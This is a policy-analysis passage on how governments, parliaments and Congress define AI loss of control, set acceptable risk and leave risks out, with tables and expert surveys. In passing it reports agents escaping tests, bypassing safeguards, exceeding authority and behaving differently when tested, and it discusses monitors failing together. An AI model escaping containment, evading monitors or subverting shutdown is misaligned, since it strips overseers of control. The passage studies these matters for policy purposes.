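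There is fairly good evidence that these governments share some concerns about AI. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". EU legislators used the same words in Recital 110 of the AI Act. Both Chinese frameworks, the EU code and the scientific report that Bengio leads all mention self-replication. The proposed remedies also overlap, and one of them, a circuit breaker, would be as useful in China as in the United States.

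Teams from Brookings, an American think tank, and China's Tsinghua University have also held unofficial talks since 2019 and decided to write parallel glossaries. The American entry in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) describes loss of control as a context in which people "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The Chinese entry includes almost the same condition, that people can't exercise "effective oversight and intervention" over a system, but it also covers a system that fails to follow human-intended objectives.

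The first half is much wider, though. A navigation app that sends a driver to the wrong town has failed to follow its user's objectives, but hardly anyone in London or Brussels would call that a loss of control. Tsinghua CISS also notes that Chinese literature has no established definition, and uses the same term for the "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In that case, terrorists gain knowledge from an AI system that is working properly. The EU code puts this risk under a separate heading, and in most Western texts it would count as misuse.

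Both Chinese frameworks include self-awareness in their account of how AI might escape control, while none of the Western definitions requires it. An agent can copy itself to another server without being self-aware, as a computer virus does. Nobody knows how to measure self-awareness, and an official who waited for signs of it would miss most of the incidents of 2026.

The most serious objection is about who should control AI. Sheehan and Singer write that the party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". China Media Project cites the content standard as a reason for caution about claims of convergence, and reports that 10 of the 17 Chinese companies that signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024 also helped write the standard. Under the broad Chinese definition, a censor could sincerely call a model out of control for discussing Taiwan's democratisation, because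 the model has departed from the objectives its overseers set.

This objection shows that the Chinese state has an additional worry, but not that its worry about runaway systems is insincere. A party that wants to control everything has an obvious reason to fear a machine that nobody controls. In their study, Wasil and Durgin found experts in both countries describing systems that escape human control. But they had searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common this worry is, or how many officials disagree or don't care.

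The claim also depends on Western governments sharing a single definition of loss of control, but the EU code and the 2026 scientific report differ over whether control must be hard to regain to count as lost. On that point, the EU definition is arguably closer to the last part of the Chinese one than to the one in Bengio's report.

Clark is probably right about the central case, an AI system that resists or evades the people running it, but wrong if he means that the official terms have the same scope. Negotiators could avoid much of this difficulty by naming specific behaviours. Chinese regulators could apply a treaty ban on "loss of control" to a chatbot that produces forbidden opinions. Both governments would have far less to argue about in translation if the treaty instead required them to report any model that copied itself to an outside server without permission.

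## Acceptable risk and responsibility: how parliaments describe the same danger

In Britain and the United States, it would mostly fall to legislators to impose a duty to report an escaped model. Their job differs from that of ministers, who have a programme to defend, so they tend to describe the danger differently. Their committees call witnesses who disagree, question ministers in public, and usually end up asking who is responsible and how much risk people should have to accept.

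In January 2025 Peter Kyle sent the first full edition of Bengio's scientific report to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) opened his covering letter with growth, living standards and "a decade of national renewal" before turning to the report.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing on 13 October 2026 at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety. MPs then put that evidence to current staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning the AI Security Institute and senior officials. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when it would act.

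Committees also ask about conflicts of interest. Onwurah spent the second half of her House of Commons letter of September 2026 on Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, a state research funder, and had just taken a lobbying role with Anthropic. She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict of interest too large to manage through recusal.

Committees have their own bias, though, towards recommending new rules. MPs who recommend a rule don't have to pay for it or answer for a company that leaves the country, and if they found no gaps in the existing rules, their report would get very little attention.

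### From twelve challenges to ten gaps

The British sequence starts with *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report that MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published two months before Sunak's speech. They listed twelve challenges of governing AI, including bias, privacy, copyright, jobs and legal liability, with the existential challenge last. MPs treated the existential challenge as a belief some people held, and the list format let them include it without deciding whether those people were right.

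In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords communications committee called concerns about existential risk exaggerated. It took catastrophes more seriously and, unusually, specified their scale as more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in financial damage. The committee thought such an event unlikely within three years, or by February 2027, but couldn't rule it out. It also warned that nobody had agreed on what the early signs would be.

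The peers thought the government had become too focused on a narrow idea of AI safety and should turn back towards opportunity and nearer-term risks, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. AI was making existing crimes easier and cheaper to commit, and the law firm Burges Salmon says the peers wanted faster action on cyber security, counter-terrorism, child abuse material and disinformation.

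The Lords report still called for mandatory safety tests, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. Someone who thinks extinction is a distraction can still want the state to check whether a model helps people attack a hospital, and that check is much the same whether or not extinction is the concern.

By May 2024 the voluntary approach was already running into problems. The safety institute had been unable to access some developers' models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Greg Clark, then chair of the science committee, wanted the next government to name the developers who refused, which was about the strongest step it could take without a law (Wired-Gov).

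The next major report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), was much tougher. Published on 18 November, it identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and how much risk are acceptable. The government also can't require access to models, independent checks of companies' claims, evidence of safety before release, or reports of incidents, and it lacks the power to halt a deployment. MPs want tighter controls on training and companies' internal use of models, and stronger safeguards for releases that can't be reversed, such as models whose weights anyone can download. The last two gaps are weak remedies for people who suffer harm and weak protection for whistleblowers.

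The MPs' summary does not use the words "catastrophic" or "existential", and it gives no death toll or probability. The tone has changed since 2023 because of how much the MPs want the state to be able to do. They cite agents that had broken out of tests, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards, as well as an October warning from the head of MI5. In 2026 a committee had incidents to investigate and former insiders to question, while in 2023 it could only report that some people were worried.

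Three different committees wrote these reports, so no single group changed its mind. But seven of the business committee's eleven members belong to the prime minister's party, which makes its report harder to dismiss as opposition politics. When Burnham set out his four principles twelve days later, Byrne told him they echoed the report. None of the four principles deals with the first gap.

MPs and peers made the clearest statement about who should answer for harm in a report on other AI risks. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers fake sexual images, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. The committee found that powerful developers were too free to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, and argued that whoever is best able to prevent the harm should be responsible for it.

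That is a good rule, though it won't always make the developer responsible. A hospital can't inspect the inside of a model it has bought, so the developer should be responsible for hidden flaws in it. But if the hospital gives an AI agent access to every patient's records when it needs only one ward's, the hospital is better placed to prevent any resulting harm.

### Trust as the link between safety and growth

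As its title suggests, the business committee's *Guardrails for growth* argues that controlling the risks of AI is also a way to make the economy grow. The committee reasons that Britain will benefit from AI only if firms and public services across the country use it, that they won't use it unless they trust it, and that the incidents of 2026 damaged that trust.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts the potential gain at up to £38 billion of extra output a year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Both figures come from the top of a range of estimates by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. At the bottom of the range, they would be less than a third as large.

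MPs had already written in *Governance of AI*, the science committee's final report of 2024, that AI could deliver on its promise if the government secured the public's trust. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made a similar argument to a committee after a visit to India, saying that people too often think of innovation and safety as a trade-off, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

A measure that makes AI safer can also reduce public trust in it. Mandatory incident reporting, one of the committee's own proposals, would regularly give the public bad news. A government that wanted trust for the sake of growth might prefer to hear about incidents privately. The committee would presumably answer that people would lose trust as soon as a concealed incident leaked. That may well be true, but only research on trust can settle how people react to warnings. The case for reporting is stronger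 without this claim, because other companies need to know what went wrong whether or not the news puts customers off.

### Congress: who decides?

In May 2024 four American senators from both parties, led by Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI policy after nine forums with company heads, researchers and campaigners. The roadmap covered long-term risks alongside jobs, elections and copyright, and proposed at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. On safety, the senators mostly asked Senate committees to consider rules. They encouraged companies not to release systems that failed to meet industry standards, which leaves the industry to decide how much risk is acceptable.

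In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely various AI incidents are, including loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes the bill's definition of loss of control in full. The definition lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as loss of control. They include subverting a shutdown mechanism, pursuing goals other than those people intended, and altering safety constraints without permission.

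Only the seventh item in the definition, unpredictable behaviour, has to be "harmful to humanity". The first requires only that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". A chatbot that writes 120 words when someone asks for 100 has arguably done that. A court might decide that the senators meant harm to humanity to apply to all seven, but that isn't the most natural reading of the sentence. The definition is about as broad as the one in the Tsinghua glossary.

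A wide definition may help people spot trouble early, but it works badly in a bill about likelihood. Under this wording, the Department of Energy would have to report a nearly 100 percent chance of losing control of almost any popular model, and nobody would learn anything about the chance of a disaster.

Stix and colleagues warn against this kind of "crying wolf" and instead suggest three degrees of loss of control, all of which the senators' definition covers. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and of the utmost severity, such as human extinction.

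The incidents of summer 2026 changed the mood in Congress as they did in Westminster. On 21 July Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed mandatory government testing of the most advanced models but voluntary reporting of incidents, according to a news report published by Senator Warner's office (2026). By late September he wanted reporting to be mandatory too. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cites another cause for the change in mood, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned on leaving that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030 or so.

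Warner's new bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill's terms. A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable standards. Developers of frontier models would have to give the board access at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

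On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, which blocked the bill for the time being. Trump and the technology executives signed their voluntary Joint Commitment the same day.

Cruz said he shared the concerns and was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader. He objected mainly to who would decide. He said Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and described AI as a race with China.

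His alternative was not close to a vote. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiators might not be able to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Two weeks earlier, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) had described a draft from Senate negotiators that would create a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Twenty campaign groups had asked the Senate not to override state laws in exchange for federal rules. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for government rather than companies to set binding standards, and for states to stay free to add their own.

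The proposals differ in how much risk they would tolerate and in who decides. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), so the acceptable risk from that technology is zero. A duty of care would allow any risk that a reasonable developer would take, which courts would have to work out case by case, probably after something had gone wrong. Warner would have left the level to his board. A House Democrat's draft would make it easier to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Companies would then decide how much risk to take based on what they might have to pay, which can't work when the damages would exceed what the company could pay.

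### What a number would require

Acceptable risk is a level of danger that people agree to live with in return for some benefit. Other industries define it in numbers. A common benchmark in American nuclear regulation is that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Aircraft regulators want any failure that would bring down an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a peer said that AI resembles nuclear technology in its range of uses, but that private companies are developing AI, whereas governments developed nuclear power (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer thought this partly explained why governments were so reluctant to regulate AI.

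Suppose Parliament applied the nuclear figure to AI and told each developer to keep its chance of causing a catastrophe below one in 10,000 a year.

Parliament would have to define a catastrophe before choosing a risk limit, because no single limit would suit both the peers' figure of 1,000 deaths and human extinction. If a catastrophe meant 1,000 deaths, a developer exactly at the limit of one in 10,000 a year would cause a tenth of a death a year on average. If it meant human extinction, the same limit would allow an average of 800,000 deaths a year. Reducing that to a tenth of a death would require a limit of one in 80 billion.

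The total risk also rises with the number of developers. If ten companies were each exactly at the limit, their combined risk would be about one in 1,000 a year, or 1 percent over a decade.

Each developer would then have to work backwards from the limit. If its agents carried out a million long tasks a year and exceeded their authority in one of every hundred, there would be 10,000 such cases a year, and each could have at most a one in 100 million chance of ending in catastrophe. In the British institute's summer tests, agents exceeded their authority in about one run in twelve.

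This is less hopeless than it sounds, because safeguards multiply. If monitoring misses one case in 1,000, containment fails in one of every 1,000 cases that monitoring misses, and one in 100 of the agents that get past both causes a catastrophe, the developer is exactly at the limit:

10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

But an agent that can fool the monitoring is probably also better than average at escaping the container. If half the agents that beat the first safeguard also beat the second, the annual risk rises to about one in 20, which is 500 times the limit. Neither safeguard has become less effective on average cases, but the developer was wrong to assume that they fail independently.

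All these inputs are invented, and nobody can yet replace them with reliable ones. A developer who tried to measure the risk by running the system and counting disasters would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the risk is below one in 10,000 a year. Running thousands of copies at once doesn't solve this, because copies of one model share the same flaws and might all fail together. Companies also replace their best models every few months, so the record would cover a model that nobody uses any more.

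Nuclear engineers can't wait 30,000 years either, so they measure how often each pump and valve fails and calculate how those failures could combine. AI developers don't have comparable failure data. They would need to know how often a monitor misses deception by a model more capable than any they have tested, and some models already behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Stix and colleagues decided not to estimate the probability of losing control, and they plotted twelve scenarios by severity and persistence on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100.

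Even the nuclear figures are somewhat doubtful. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, with at least five core meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the benchmark rate, though it combines old and new designs and reactors under different countries' rules. The three Fukushima meltdowns shared a single cause, as do the failures when the agent beats both safeguards.

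A rough estimate could still be useful, though perhaps more for showing that a company is far over the limit than for confirming that one is under it. If a developer's own engineers put the risk at one in 100, the company would be over the limit even if they were wrong by a factor of ten. Writing the calculation down would also let outsiders challenge its assumptions, such as the one that safeguards are independent.

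When a model's risk is near the threshold, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers must show that the risk is below one in 10,000, no frontier model will pass and the threshold amounts to a ban, but if regulators must show that it is above, no model will fail. The business committee leans towards putting the burden on developers, since it counts the absence of safety evidence before release as a gap. Most of its other proposals, such as access to models and a power to stop deployment, would let officials act without knowing the probability. Cruz's independent judges would need the same kind of rule, because without one a company's lawyers could win every case by pointing out that the government had no reliable estimate of the risk.

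## What official texts leave out

No government has published an estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. That gap is easy to spot, but others are harder to judge because every text leaves out most subjects. A critic who calls a missing subject an omission needs some reason to have expected the text to cover it.

### A test for omission

A document omits a risk if three conditions hold:

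1. The risk falls within the document's stated scope.
2. Comparable documents name it.
3. Evidence for it was available when the authors wrote.

Silence on a risk counts as an omission only if it meets all three conditions. The Paris statement's silence on biological weapons in February 2025 meets them. The statement covered AI safety in general, ministers at Seoul had named such weapons nine months earlier, and the International AI Safety Report had reviewed the evidence two weeks before. The Bletchley Declaration's silence on recursive self-improvement fails the third condition, because in November 2023 the case for worrying about it rested almost entirely on argument.

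The test is lenient towards governments in two ways. Authors can narrow a text's scope to avoid an awkward subject. And if every government keeps quiet about the same risk, the second condition is never met, so the silence doesn't count as an omission. A text that passes may still deserve criticism, but critics would have to object to its scope or to the silence of all the governments.

### Ten documents and eight items

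In the table, "central" means that an item is one of the text's main subjects, usually with its own section or requirement. "Mentioned" means that the text covers it more briefly. "Absent" means that the text doesn't cover it, apart from any passing reference in a long report. "Military" refers to governments' use of AI in their armed forces, and "probability" to a figure for the chance of very large harm.

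| Document | Biological and chemical misuse | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Recursive self-improvement | Military | Extreme concentration of power | Job loss and discrimination | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak's speech, October 2023 | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Central | Central | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Central | Absent |
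| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| Harris's speech, November 2023 | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Central | Absent |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent (excluded) | Absent | Central | Absent |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Central | Absent |
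| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Central | Central | Central | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent |
| America's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Central | Central | Mentioned | Absent | Central (as an aim) | Absent | Central (jobs only) | Absent |
| China's framework 2.0, September 2025 | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | Central | Central | Central | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Central | Absent |

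Two of these entries could easily have been classified differently. Recital 110 of the AI Act, which Uuk and colleagues quote in full, lists the risk of models "training other models". Companies routinely use a large model to train a smaller, weaker one, which isn't recursive self-improvement. But legislators put the phrase beside self-replication, which suggests that they meant something less routine, so the entry is "mentioned". The Chinese framework refers to "leaps in intelligence", but its entry is "absent" because it doesn't describe AI building AI.

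The other doubtful entry is for concentration of power in the Paris statement. Its signatories wanted to avoid "market concentration" in AI. A company that dominates a market can still lose in court or have to obey a new law, whereas extreme concentration of power means a small group escapes such checks. The entry is therefore "absent". The entry for Executive Order 14110, in which Biden told agencies to watch for concentrated control of inputs such as chips, is "absent" for the same reason. A more generous reader would mark both as "mentioned".

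### What larger counts have found

Ten famous documents are a poor sample of what governments write. Several research teams have read far more government documents, or read them more systematically.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) lists every risk named in eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and in 16 policies from nine AI companies. It groups them from the bottom up into 314 detailed categories under 45 broader ones. Both the line-by-line reading and the grouping were done by hand to avoid a language model's errors.

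EU and Chinese policies each covered 23 of the 45 broader categories, but the AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only seven of the EU's 23. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* counts seven categories common to the EU, China and the US but lists ten, including privacy, discrimination, automated decisions and unfair market practices. The list does not include biological weapons, and its closest category to loss of control is the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. Only the Chinese rules covered disruption of the social order, and only Biden's order covered the disempowerment of workers, which none of the companies' policies mentioned.

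This method can show which risks one government names and another doesn't, but it can't find a risk missing from all 24 documents, because such a risk never becomes a category. The team also left out the companies' policies on when a model is too dangerous to release, where the companies discuss the most severe risks.

Researchers can avoid the first problem by starting from an outside list of risks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) checked 684 U.S. federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 against 24 risks drawn from research on AI. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on whether it ignored each risk, mentioned it briefly or described measures against it.

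| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents that describe measures in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 21 | 3% | 1 |

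Eight of the ten famous documents at least mention loss of control, but only about one in 18 of the 684 federal documents mentions AI that pursues its own goals. The two categories aren't identical, and many of the federal documents are narrow bills with no reason to discuss either. Still, someone who follows only speeches and summits will overestimate how much of the government is working on the problem.

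Even these low figures may overstate how many documents cover these risks. The study uses classifications from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which warns that the language model that classified the documents tends to label them as covering a risk when they only contain governance language. The count also ends before the incidents of summer 2026 and includes proposals that never became law.

American states paid even less attention to runaway AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared all 18 published reports by state committees on AI with a database of 65 documents that classify AI risks. Nearly half of the database documents discuss AI pursuing its own goals, but none of the state reports does. Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm come up in 16 percent of the state reports according to the paper's table (13 percent according to its text), compared with 57 percent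 of the database documents. The states gave more weight to some other subjects. Half of their reports discuss systems that work worse for some groups of people, compared with 17 percent of the database documents, and half discuss AI whose workings are hard to see or explain, compared with 33 percent.

Migineishvili and colleagues concede that the comparison is lopsided, because the documents in the database were chosen for cataloguing risks. Indiana's committee was studying how state agencies use AI, and Wisconsin's task force was looking at how the state could profit from it, so neither had much reason to discuss an AI system escaping from a laboratory in California. On the first condition, the lack of discussion is therefore mostly silence and not omission.

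### African strategies

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied countries that build no frontier models. They read 35 speeches and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They rated each strategy's tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and level of detail about institutions.

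All fourteen strategies scored "high" on development, but only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored "high" on safety. Six scored "low" on safety: those of Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia. When governments discussed danger, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. They paid very little attention to concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology or the risks of increasingly capable systems. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed the prevailing view with the words "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI".

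The ratings are the judgments of two people, who don't report how often they agreed. They conclude that the strategies seem to give structural risks "no attention at all", but they also credit Kenya's strategy with discussing the power of technology platforms and "data colonialism", so the conclusion is too strong. The main pattern is still too uniform for these problems to change it much.

African national AI strategies may neglect severe risks because a government short of doctors and electricity has more urgent problems than superintelligence. Iluobe and Selvan reply that several AI harms have already arrived, and that countries which wait will have to live with rules that others wrote. Their first point doesn't address the severe risks. Their second is stronger, but an African government can't inspect a model in San Francisco, and it might reasonably leave loss of control out of its national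 strategy and raise it at the United Nations instead.

### The complaint about Bletchley

In 2023 the most prominent complaint about omission concerned harms that were already happening. Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter to Sunak that called the summit a "missed opportunity". They objected that a closed event was concentrating on speculative dangers from frontier models while people were already being fired by algorithm and unfairly profiled for loans, and that the workers and communities most affected had hardly any part in it. The critical scholars whom Oldenburg and Papyshev describe take a similar position.

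The organisers wrote in their introduction to the summit that the focus on frontier AI was not meant to play down bias, misinformation or automation, and that existing international and national processes were better placed to deal with those. A government spokesperson defended the guest list as the right mix of expertise.

The complaint is wrong about the declaration's text. Signatories called for work on fairness, bias and privacy, and job loss and discrimination is the only column in the table with no entry marked "absent". The complaint is much stronger when applied to priorities and invitations, because mentioning a harm in the declaration did not mean that people concerned about it were invited. The organisers replied that these harms were outside the scope, which they had set themselves. Their reply holds up only if other processes were dealing with the harms, and Sunak had said a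 few days earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate.

Others criticized the Bletchley Declaration for the opposite reason. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) records that Peter Kyle, then in opposition, responded to it by calling for binding requirements on companies that develop powerful AI. Experiments would be needed to establish whether talk of extinction draws public attention away from present harms.

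### Governments' own armies

When officials warn about AI and weapons, they nearly always mean a terrorist's virus or a hostile state's malware. They seldom list their own armed forces among the possible causes of a catastrophe.

Some of this silence has a good legal reason and so doesn't count as an omission under the test. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) notes that Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes military, defence and national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states. The mandate of the UN's scientific panel covers only non-military AI.

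The Bletchley Declaration does not explicitly exclude military uses of AI, but it does not discuss them either. Two days earlier, Biden had ordered a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, and on the day of the declaration Harris announced in London that 30 countries had joined an American commitment on the responsible military use of AI. Because governments discussed military AI and catastrophic risk in separate documents, a reader of the declaration would not learn that its signatories might themselves cause a catastrophe.

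Hung and colleagues found that 415 of their 684 documents mention national security, more than any other sector. Federal officials often discuss AI in defence, but as something to use or protect rather than as a source of risk. America's AI Action Plan, for example, makes military adoption a goal. The researchers' own list has the same gap, because it puts weapons under "malicious actors", a term few governments would apply to themselves.

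Outsiders can't easily measure what official texts leave out. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) records a confirmed absence of rules as a finding, but it excludes defence, where outsiders can't tell an unpublished rule from a missing one.

### Concentrated power

The argument that AI could concentrate power to an extreme degree is that it could do the work of soldiers, police and clerks. Rulers have always needed these people, who can refuse orders. Whoever controlled such an AI would need far fewer people to cooperate. A company with the best models could come to hold similar power over a state.

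Official texts rarely mention this risk in any form. Of those in the table, only the EU's code of practice does, in a list of further risks that companies should consider. The UN's advisers included the concentration of wealth and power among the risks on which they polled experts for their 2024 report, and the academic literature that Uuk and colleagues reviewed that year also covered it.

That literature is evidence that the idea was available, but not that it is right. So the third condition is the doubtful one, but it was equally doubtful for loss of control in 2023, when Sunak and the Bletchley signatories mentioned that risk anyway. By mid-2025, the idea's absence from a document as wide-ranging as America's AI Action Plan looks like an omission.

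### No probabilities

None of the ten documents gives a figure for the chance of a catastrophe. In the passages of their letter that Byrne published, the directors of the AI Security Institute said only that it is "highly uncertain" how far AI's self-improvement will go.

No other government's AI document gives a probability either, so the omission stands out only in comparison with official documents on other hazards. Britain's National Risk Register of 2023 put the chance of a pandemic within five years at between 5 and 25 percent, but it classed AI as a long-term "chronic" risk and left AI off its risk chart.

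Officials have records of past pandemics but none of past AI catastrophes, so they have reason to be less certain about AI. They could still express that uncertainty as a range of probabilities, and 5 to 25 percent is already a wide one. "Highly uncertain" could mean anything from one in a million to one in two, and those probabilities call for very different policies.

### Why the gaps are there

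Four plausible explanations for these omissions are legal scope, diplomacy, self-interest and a lack of evidence. They predict different patterns, so the documents provide some evidence for choosing between them.

If a text leaves out a subject because of its legal scope, the same governments should cover that subject elsewhere. This holds for military use in Europe, and partly in America. If diplomacy explains the omission, governments should raise the subject in their own statements but drop it when they need other countries to sign. Military use fits this explanation too. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the invitation to Beijing as a key question for the Bletchley organisers, and a text meant for both Chinese and American signatures was unlikely to say much about either country's military.

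If governments leave out a risk because they lack evidence for it, the risk should enter official texts as evidence arrives. Recursive self-improvement followed this pattern. It was missing in 2023, appeared in EU lists by 2025, and was central to Burnham's warning in November 2026, after the institute had seen signs that AI was speeding up its own development. The missing probabilities also fit this explanation, since governments omit them even in statements they issue alone.

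Of the subjects left out, concentrated power is the one whose omission seems most likely to come from self-interest. Diplomacy can't be the main reason, because the subject is also missing from speeches and plans that needed no other government's agreement. Governments are among those who could gain the power, and when Trump writes of American "dominance", he presents concentrated power as something to win. The EU does name the risk, but Schwab and colleagues class it as hosting no frontier developer, so it has less to gain from staying quiet. The EU is only one case, though, and Hung and colleagues offer a less cynical explanation. They point out that it is hard to agree on who should benefit, and that when harm builds up slowly, there is no obvious person to hold responsible. Those difficulties alone might lead a civil servant with a deadline to leave the subject out.

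## Expert disagreement and how official wording represents it

Governments don't publish a probability of AI catastrophe, but researchers have collected thousands of estimates from people who work on AI, ranging from almost zero to near certainty. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). An official could truthfully quote either man, but surveys are a better guide because they show how many people give estimates near each extreme and how many fall in between.

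### The 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. In October 2023, the team contacted everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people responded. They varied the wording of the question about extinction between respondents to see how much it affected the answers.

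| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, once machines outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

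On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 38 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. On the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, between 41 and 51 percent did. The 51 percent figure must belong to the question about control, the only one with a median answer as high as 10 percent.

The median estimate for extinction through loss of control over AI was twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, even though the first can't be more likely than the second, which includes it. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent. Disaster is probably easier to believe in when the question describes how it would happen. Grace and colleagues mention a far more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked.

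Only 15 percent of those invited took part, and worried researchers might have been more likely to respond. Grace, in *FAQ*, gives good reasons to doubt that this inflated the median. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 percent. These reasons are weaker for the high estimates. About a tenth of respondents had a particular interest in those effects, and about a tenth put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25 percent or more, so the two groups could overlap a good deal.

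Surveying a different group can change the answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasters who resembled junior AI professionals of a kind common in the AI safety community. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes, about twice the share in the 2023 survey.

### One set of answers, several true headlines

Grace and colleagues published enough figures to sort a hundred typical respondents by the chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome:

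| Chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | Respondents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42 |
| 5% to just under 10% | 20 |
| 10% to just under 25% | 28 |
| 25% or more | 10 |

These figures support several accurate summaries, and a minister could choose whichever suited the policy. The median is 5 percent, so a newspaper can report that the typical expert thinks extinction unlikely. The last two rows add up to 38, so another can report that over a third of experts put the chance at 10 percent or more. It is also true that most researchers (58 of them) put the risk at 5 percent or more, and that nine in ten put it below 25 percent.

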